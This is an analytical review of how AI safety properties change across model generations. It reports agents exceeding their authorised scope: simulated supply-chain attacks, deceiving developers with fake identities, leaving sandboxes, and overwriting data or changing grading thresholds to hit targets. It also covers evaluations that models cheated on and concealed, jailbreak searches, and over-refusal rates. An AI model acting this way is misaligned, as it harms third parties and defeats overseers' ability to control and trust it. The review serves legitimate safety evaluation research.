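Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed, with the new safeguards in place, a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

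This result is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because OpenAI gives no failure rates from before or after. The replay also tested the whole system, so most of the improvement could have come from the monitor, with the model nearly as likely to overstep as before. And OpenAI already knew what to look for in these tasks, whereas nobody had anticipated the original kind of failure.

The "low severity" rating also covers behavior that one might expect to be rated higher. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its user's account and tried, without good reason, to log in to machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The login attempts failed and the command timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

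### More actions, more chances to fail

OpenAI points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. As with repeated tries in a conversation, a higher failure rate on long jobs therefore doesn't prove that an agent's behaviour gets worse as it works.

Two agents with the same task can differ greatly in exposure. An agent that stops at the first barrier has one chance to break through it, while one that spends an hour looking for weaknesses has many. Comparing agents per job therefore mixes this difference with any difference in how they choose each action.

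OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs. This would make overstepping more likely at each action as the run continued, on top of the risk added by taking more actions. When OpenAI trained a model to remember its instructions, the model stayed within its limits through longer runs. That is better evidence than a correlation between run length and failure, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. But the company published no figures, and it changed other things about the model too.

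### Agents under pressure from a user

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents keep to workplace rules under pressure to break them. The 13 models tested had tools for tasks such as managing files or payments. In most hostile runs, a second language model played a user with a hidden goal, such as getting the agent to send a confidential report outside the company without approval. In the others, the pressure came from documents or tool results. The runs averaged 14.7 turns.

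The researchers checked what each agent did, because its final reply can be misleading. An agent may write a cautious message after sharing the file. Judging by the final reply alone missed 22% of the unsafe outcomes.

They also ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times, and counted it as a failure if any run ended with a forbidden action. The table shows some of the results. The third column is what the repeated-tries formula predicts if every combination is equally risky.

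| Model | Failed in one run | Predicted for ten runs | Failed in ten runs | Initial refusals later abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 26% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 57% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 93% | 51% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | over 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | over 99% | 87% | 60% |

Repeated runs exposed more failures in every model, so a single run understates how many situations are dangerous. But the failure rates rose much more slowly than the formula predicts. GPT-4o never failed in about half of the combinations, even after ten runs, so it must have failed repeatedly in some of the others. Developers can find and correct a failure more easily when it recurs in particular situations than when it could happen anywhere.

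The last column measures whether models kept refusing after they first refused. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely gave up a refusal, while Mistral Large 3 gave up most of its refusals. These figures need some caution because Asif and colleagues report that Sol refused at first and later failed in 4% of hostile runs, but failed in only 2% of hostile runs overall. The two percentages can't both describe the same runs, so they probably come from different sets.

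In 16 unsafe runs that the researchers traced turn by turn, no agent failed in the first four turns, and half of the failures came after about turn 10. This timing may not mean that the agents weakened as the interaction went on, because many of the attacks begin with legitimate requests, which give an agent little opportunity to fail early.

Another comparison gives better evidence that failures depend on more than the number of chances to fail. The researchers tested a version of the attacker that couldn't see the agent's replies, and every model failed less often against it. GPT-4o failed 11% of the time against this version and 22% of the time against the adaptive attacker. If the runs were equally long, the number of chances can't explain the difference. The adaptive attacker made better use of each chance, so the result still doesn't show that the agent's own resistance fell.

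On this benchmark, OpenAI's newer models are clearly safer. The share of hostile runs that ended in a forbidden action fell from 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22% for GPT-4o, 15% for GPT-4.5 and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol didn't become safer just by refusing more, since it wrongly refused 7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.6 took forbidden actions in only 4% of hostile runs but refused 17% of legitimate tasks.

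Newer models don't always do better, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 are both newer than GPT-4o but failed far more often. The attacker also used the same method on every target, so the results don't show how Sol would do against attackers that had improved as much as it had.

### When nobody asks for the attack

BLINDSPOT's agents mostly failed because someone manipulated them. OpenAI's long-running model overstepped its limits without being manipulated, and other agents have done the same with more serious results.

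Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents in July 2026, and that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The breach shows that such behaviour can affect real organisations, but a single incident can't establish whether newer models overstep their limits more often.

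The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated networks, in 122 runs by its own count. During the tests, agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

Incidents like these gave AISI a way to compare models. It built a simulation in which an agent had an authorised cybersecurity task but could also attack software outside its scope. AISI published the results in September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*.

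GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with Sol completing an attack in three and Astra in 14. If those were the counts, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

By the definition used here, this property eroded across three successive OpenAI models. Along the way, Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, actions that would be serious by themselves.

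### What the test conditions do to the number

The attacks took place entirely inside a simulation. AISI switched off OpenAI's classifiers for blocking harmful cyber activity, so the 29.2% rate is for the model without those classifiers, not the finished product. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent that knows the ordinary approaches have failed has more reason to try something out of bounds. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would do this in everyday work.

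Unclear instructions could explain only some of the attacks. According to Help Net Security, AISI later tightened the wording to limit the task explicitly to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, and it sometimes justified the attack as not dangerous or not forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

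This makes Astra and Sol harder to compare. Part of the gap between them may come from how the simulation answered, because Sol never asked and so never received a reply it could take as encouragement. Asking first is a good habit, and a plain "no" might have stopped some of the attacks. But a careful agent wouldn't treat a vague automated message as permission to attack someone else's software. People also give vague replies, and many agents run with nobody available to answer.

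Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently, in ways that are hard to predict. It might attack more freely because no real person can be hurt, or hold back because it expects someone to read the transcript.

### More willing, or better at finishing?

A completed attack requires the model to start one and then succeed:

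$$P(\text{completed})=P(\text{starts})\times P(\text{finishes}\mid\text{starts})$$

Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, a 4.6-fold difference. Either willingness to start attacks or ability to finish them could account for this. If Astra finishes every attack it starts, Sol could start attacks just as often but finish only about a fifth of them. If the two models are equally good at finishing attacks, Astra must start them 4.6 times as often.

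A later AISI test measured whether models could complete a different attack, this time an authorised one. The models had to take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and Sol in none. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching the network.

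Taking over a network is mainly a technical task, while the supply-chain attack also required deceiving developers. But a model that always finishes one difficult operation is likely to be much better at finishing others than a model that never does, so ability could plausibly explain most, and perhaps all, of the gap between Astra and Sol.

Data on attempts support the same conclusion. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The institute defined cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal. Failed attempts counted too, so the measure depends less on skill than a count of completed attacks would.

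All five models that Britain's AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 12.6% for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI found no clear trend with capability among the five and concluded that training, including alignment training, strongly influences cheating.

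So willingness doesn't seem to rise automatically with capability. The evidence is limited because Astra wasn't among the five models and the monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models might also hide their attempts better, which would make their measured rates too low.

The same study gives two reasons not to rely on a model's own account of its behaviour. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI's long-running model had announced what it was doing, but monitoring can't depend on models doing so.

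AISI's description of the Astra results suggests some increase in willingness. AISI reports that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities, including steps short of a completed attack, at a higher rate than the older models. But creating a convincing fake identity also takes skill, so counting these earlier steps only partly separates willingness from skill.

Astra's higher rate of completed attacks could also come partly from doing more work per run. If Sol and Astra had the same chance of completing an attack per unit of work, Astra would need to do about 5.3 times as much work per run as Sol to reach 29.2%. That is a large difference, but it is possible if Sol tends to give up early.

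AISI could separate these explanations by recording how often each model starts an unsanctioned attack, when in the run it starts, and how far the attack gets. It could also make the out-of-scope attack so easy that every model can finish it. If Astra still attacked far more often than Sol, the difference would have to come from greater willingness to attack or from working longer, and comparing the models after the same number of actions would show which.

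The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy Astra than to its developer. An agent that used to try to exceed its limits and fail does more damage once it succeeds, even if it tries no more often. For the developer, if Astra has become more willing to exceed its limits, something in its training probably needs correcting. If it has only become better at succeeding, the older models had the same tendency and their failures hid it.

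### OpenAI's contrary evidence

OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. OpenAI's safety report cites a new set of alignment tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. The report also describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, but the launch announcement did not mention these tests, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

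In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls. Astra responded more safely when someone asked it, as an agent, to help with fraud or a violent attack.

These results are compatible with AISI's. Most coding tasks give an agent no reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI created a situation where an attack offered a way forward after other approaches had failed. A model may overstep less often in ordinary work and more often in rare situations where overstepping helps. The increase in those rare situations would barely affect an average over 54,000 tasks. Refusing a harmful request also depends on recognising someone else's harmful purpose, which doesn't help when the model comes up with the harmful plan itself.

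The favourable results are somewhat less convincing because Astra may have behaved well in order to pass. Transformer, a news publication about AI, points out that the model is remarkably aware of being evaluated. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its new model is better behaved. AISI, an outside body, reported a result that went against the model, but it covered only one kind of situation, which AISI had designed to provoke the behaviour.

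### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI did so because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

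This time OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, whereas with the long-running model it had learned of the problem only from internal use. No published rate compares GPT-6.1 with Astra, so the decision doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 was worse. OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard after a summer of incidents.

By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. It succeeded in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A faster agent may have fewer chances to overstep on any one job, but that advantage disappears if people then give it longer jobs.

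The Zero Energy results come from an authorised task, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 stays in scope. If AISI ran its supply-chain simulation on GPT-6.2, the result would be easier to interpret than the comparison between Sol and Astra. Astra may already finish nearly every attack it starts. If so, greater ability could raise the rate only a little, and a rate well above 29.2% for GPT-6.2 under the same conditions would point to greater willingness to attack.

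## The same tests run on successive generations

AISI's simulation compared three OpenAI models in one kind of situation. Other researchers have run the same tests of refusal, over-refusal and rule-following on successive releases from several developers. Their results are useful to anyone deciding whether to switch to a new version, but they are weaker evidence about how capability affects safety.

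### Gemma's refusals weakened, then recovered

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a program to search for new attacks on each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The program started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and repeatedly altered and combined them, testing the results on each model and keeping the best of each kind.

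Mitra ran three searches per model, each with a different random seed and about 10,000 attempts. An attack succeeded if a judge model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. The success rate is the share of attacks in the final collection that succeeded, averaged over the three searches.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
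| Success after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Success of the 400 original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Cybercrime, after the search | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation, after the search | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |
| Chemical and biological, after the search | 13% | 7% | 16% | 0% |
| Copyright, after the search | 20% | 34% | 16% | 25% |

Refusal eroded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and then recovered in Gemma 4. All three searches against Gemma 3 did better than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three searches per model, results from two equally resistant models would fail to overlap 10% of the time by chance. The statistical significance reported in Mitra's first version came from a programming error, which the current version corrects.

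Gemma 3 failed on about 45 of the 400 original requests and Gemma 2 on about 21. If the requests are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the erosion is probably real, although a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels in a small sample.

Size can't explain this pattern, since each generation was larger than the last. Mitra suspects that adding image processing disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but also mentions changes in training data and post-training as possible causes. The search may also have had more harmful content to find in a more capable model. Gemma 4 processes images too, so that ability doesn't make a model unsafe by itself.

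The uneven improvement across harm categories suggests that post-training had a large role. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83% to 2%, while that of misinformation attacks fell only to 53%. If Gemma 4 were simply better at recognising harm, we would expect a more even improvement. Google may have trained it against particular kinds of request, though outsiders can't check this. The figures for a category can also vary widely between searches. One search succeeded with 69% of its copyright attacks on Gemma 4, while the other two succeeded with only 3%.

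Mitra also replayed the attacks found against one generation on the others. They succeeded only 1.4–7.9% of the time, even against Gemma 3, where a new search succeeded a third of the time. Replaying old attacks alone would have made Gemma 3 look fairly safe. Keeping a test the same can mean repeating the search for attacks, with the same number of attempts, instead of reusing old ones.

### When a performance target conflicts with a rule

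Gemma failed only when someone attacked it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examines what agents do when nobody asks them to break a rule but breaking one would help them reach a target. (This Li is not the one who challenged reasoning models' correct answers.) The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios, and its results now include models from 2026.

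In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in its files are eligible. MiniMax M2.7 found the shortfall, treated the other 25 patients' lab results as possible data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them.

Li and colleagues ran the scenarios on old and new models from nine product families. Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the model to reach the target and one that only makes reaching it attractive. Four leading models scored the runs from 0 to 5, but none scored its own. A median score of 3 or more counts as an intentional violation.

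| Family and versions | Violations, old → new | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, smaller, 3 → 3.6 | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 0905 → K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
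| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, larger, 3 → 3.6 | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Violations rose in four families and fell in five, but only two of these changes, the increases for Grok and GPT, exceed sampling noise. Grok's increase would still be clearly significant after correcting for nine comparisons, while GPT's would be borderline. The average severity score fell by more than chance would explain for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

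In BLINDSPOT, OpenAI's newer agents were much better at resisting a manipulative user. The increase for GPT in ODCV-Bench is consistent with that result, because nobody tries to manipulate the agents there.

The results also depend heavily on the setting. Agents checking statistics for a journal submission committed violations in 67% of runs, while agents doing a very similar job for a grant renewal did so in 4.5%. Another set of 40 scenarios could therefore give quite different rates, though this doesn't undermine the comparison between old and new models, since they faced the same scenarios.

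Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the same release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b committed a violation in ten runs where gpt-oss-20b didn't, and the reverse happened in four, a difference that could be due to chance. In Qwen3.6, the smaller model committed a violation in 13 runs where the larger one didn't, and the reverse happened once. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the two models may differ in training as well as size.

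Two examples show how capability can help or hurt. In a scenario about grading students, the smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and got a pass rate of 71%, below the target. The larger model read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until everyone passed. The smaller model may have avoided cheating only because it never looked for a way. In a medical scenario, the smaller Qwen model left out an expensive scan that the patient's symptoms called for, while the larger model recommended the scan even though doing so missed the cost target.

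When asked afterwards to judge their own violations, the larger models recognised a larger share of them as unethical. The larger gpt-oss model recognised 26 of 29, compared with 14 of 23 for the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model recognised 22 of 23, compared with 25 of 35. But only the larger Qwen model violated rules less often than its smaller counterpart. Wedd found a similar gap in chat models between recognising harm and acting on that recognition.

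### How much a family keeps its character

If a developer uses similar post-training from one release to the next, its new models should behave much like its old ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) argue in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that they do. They collected more than 7 million replies from 21 downloadable models and measured over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests.

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models ($r=-0.03$), so a model that refuses more harmless requests isn't reliably better at refusing harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that behaviour varies less within a model family than between families, and that post-training therefore matters more than size or architecture.

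Their evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference between families was not statistically significant for over-refusal ($p=0.07$) or harmful compliance ($p=0.14$), and the published statistics fit a comparison of only three Llama models with three Qwen models. On ToxiGen, a test that uses statements about demographic groups, they describe Llama's over-refusal as rising from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 8.6% in Llama 3.1. But Llama 3, released between those two, refused 17.1% of the harmless prompts. Qwen's rate stayed between 2.7% and 3.3% over three generations.

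Results on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that sound risky, also show changes within families. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.3% and 4.4%. Meta seems to have reduced over-refusal at some cost in harmful compliance, though the newer model is also much larger. Qwen shows that a developer can improve both. Over-refusal rose from 0.9% to 2.9% between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 while harmful compliance fell from 4.3% to 0.3%, but Qwen2.5 had low rates of both, at 0.8% and 0.2%. (These three Qwen models all have 7 billion parameters.)

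Another comparison in the audit is better evidence that post-training matters. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. On OR-Bench, the DeepSeek version complied with 15.7% of harmful requests, while Alibaba's assistant version complied with none. Both started from the same model, so the difference almost certainly comes from the training each company did afterwards.

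Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared two generations of four model families that can process images in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They gave every model the same 726 harmful prompts, written by 26 professional red-teamers. Half included an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same requests. People rated the replies, and an attack counted as successful if it produced any harmful content, even mild.

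| Models | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

GPT and Claude became more vulnerable overall, while Mistral's Pixtral and Qwen improved somewhat. GPT's entire increase in vulnerability came from prompts with images, so a text-only test would have shown a small improvement. Ford and colleagues give different rates for the older models elsewhere in the paper. With those rates, the increases for GPT and Claude would be larger and Qwen would show no improvement.

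GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused outright less often than their predecessors. Their developers may have accepted more harmful replies in order to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but the study didn't test harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the new models became more useful. The raters also changed between the two generations. A stricter second group could have made the newer models look worse, though it would probably have affected all four families.

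Despite these changes, Claude had the lowest success rate in both generations, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. The gap between Claude and Pixtral was 53 points in the first generation and 36 in the second, while no family's rate changed by more than about 10 points.

ODCV-Bench shows the same persistence, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 between the old and new violation rates across its nine model families. This supports Al Hasan and Biswas's claim better than their own statistical test does. But developers reuse training data, model designs and filters as well as post-training methods, so persistence within a family can't show which of these matters most.

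### Anthropic's tests of successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests, with each major Claude release. The clearest series of figures concerns agents that leave their sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results for five models on more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most tasks could not be completed inside it.

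Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The rate was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Lower capability is unlikely to explain this large improvement, since Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

Evaluation awareness is a more serious concern, but it probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. Of the recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion less often but left the sandbox at almost the same low rate.

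The results for refusal are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless replies slightly less often than Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. The card's summary gives no rates for these changes, so a reader can't tell how much they matter.

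As an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. This looks like the trade-off in Llama, where a model that became more willing to help with harmless requests also became more willing to help with harmful ones. However, Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 5, or better, in every test Anthropic reports.

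Although Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often, it did better on Anthropic's broader tests of misaligned behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The announcement also describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse.

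Earlier releases are harder to compare with this series. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports less undesirable behaviour overall than in Sonnet 4.6. But before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. Scores from the older and newer tests can't be compared unless Anthropic runs both models on the same set.

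The system cards also use different baselines. The Opus 5.5 card mostly compares it with Opus 5, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares them with Mythos 5 and describes the results on harmful requests as mixed. The latter card also raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". That change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so it isn't evidence that Mythos 5.1 behaves worse than Mythos 5.

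The tests continued to change with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on what is new in the Mythos 5.2 system card, lists a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public software registries. Such tests are valuable, but there are no earlier results to compare with until Anthropic also runs them on older models.

### Why a newer release isn't just a more capable model

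Of the properties tested, only staying inside a sandbox improved steadily over several releases, and the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. OpenAI's Astra, by contrast, completed unsanctioned attacks more often than the older Sol did. Refusal under attack has improved in some releases and worsened in others, as has keeping to rules that conflict with a performance target.

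Models that gained capability changed in different directions, which should not have happened if capability alone determined these properties. Violations rose by more than noise in Grok and GPT but not in the other seven families, and attacks became more successful against Claude Sonnet but less successful against Pixtral. Changes to training data, post-training and the balance between refusing and helping can easily hide any effect of capability.

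Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Comparing an older Mythos with a newer Fable would therefore mix the effects of a change in the model with those of a change in its safeguards. Outside testers may also receive a different version from the one customers get. According to Mowshowitz, the research organisation METR tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the released one.

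Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5.5 comes closest to holding capability fixed. Anthropic released them three weeks apart and reports that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, but Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about six times as often. The rate fell from 39% in the older Mythos 5 to 3.3% in Opus 5.5. About half of that fall was between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which have similar ability, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of it.

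## How to measure a safety property across generations

Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5.5 was informative because the two models have similar ability. To make such comparisons across many models, researchers need a measure of capability that doesn't depend on a single benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built one from 12 benchmarks and checked which safety tests mostly measure capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

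### Building a capability score

The researchers first rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, is the capability score:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$, and the squares of the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Among 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in results. It reflects more than size, since Llama 3 8B scored 1.10 and the much larger Falcon 40B scored only 0.54.

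A small example with invented results shows the calculation:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthful answers | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 45 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 55 | 75 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 70 | 50 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are $1/\sqrt2$. Model A's rescaled results are −1.225 for maths and −1.414 for knowledge. Their sum is −2.639, and dividing it by $\sqrt2$ gives −1.87.

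The next step is to rank the models by capability and by each safety test, and to compute Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. For truthful answers, only B and C swap places, so $\sum d^2=2$ and $\rho=0.9$. For attacks resisted, $\sum d^2=26$ and $\rho=-0.3$. In this example truthfulness tracks capability and resistance to attack doesn't, though five models are far too few to rely on.

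### Which properties tracked capability

The table shows some of the real correlations for chat models. A positive number means more capable models did better on the safety test.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −0.37 |
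| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting one kind of automated jailbreak (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.40 in magnitude as low and describe resistance to jailbreaks as largely separate from capability. Two of their three jailbreak tests support this, but the correlation for the third, TAP, is −0.43, slightly beyond their limit. This suggests that resistance to TAP erodes as capability grows, although the attack was the same for every model.

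The TruthfulQA result reverses the early finding that the largest models were the least truthful. Models may have become better at telling facts from misconceptions, or the questions may have leaked into their training data, but the correlation doesn't show which.

Two measures of the same property can also give different results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 90% confident gets 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident gets 0.24. The Brier score therefore measures accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

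The correlations also depend on training. In the NeurIPS version of their study, Ren and colleagues report that resistance to plain harmful requests correlated with capability at −0.51 in models without assistant training, but at 0.08 in chat models. Post-training apparently removed most of the tendency for more capable models to comply with such requests more.

(One set of results needs particular caution. For MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking in text games, the conference version gives correlations of about 0.5 and the later version gives about −0.5. Such similar numbers with opposite signs suggest that the researchers reversed the scoring.)

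### Why a high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. This is sensible for deciding where to spend research time, but it helps little in judging which failures matter, because a rank correlation doesn't measure how often models fail. If failure rates fall from 30% to 25% to 20% as models improve, the correlation is perfect even though the best model still fails 20% of the time.

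The correlation also does not measure how much the models' scores differ. Scores of 98.1%, 98.2% and 98.3% would give the same perfect correlation. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises.

A strong correlation with capability can be a reason to watch a property more closely. Knowledge useful for weapons grows almost in step with capability, so each new generation needs better safeguards to keep the risk from rising. When a safety score rises with capability, Ren and colleagues still recommend tracking it, because the improvement may not be enough to solve the problem.

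### A partial replication on newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, not the current frontier, on four safety benchmarks for agents. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two exams of knowledge and reasoning. (This is a third Wang, unconnected with the studies of planted content and sycophancy.)

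Their first result shows that correlations from a small sample of models can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe behaviour in agents' records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

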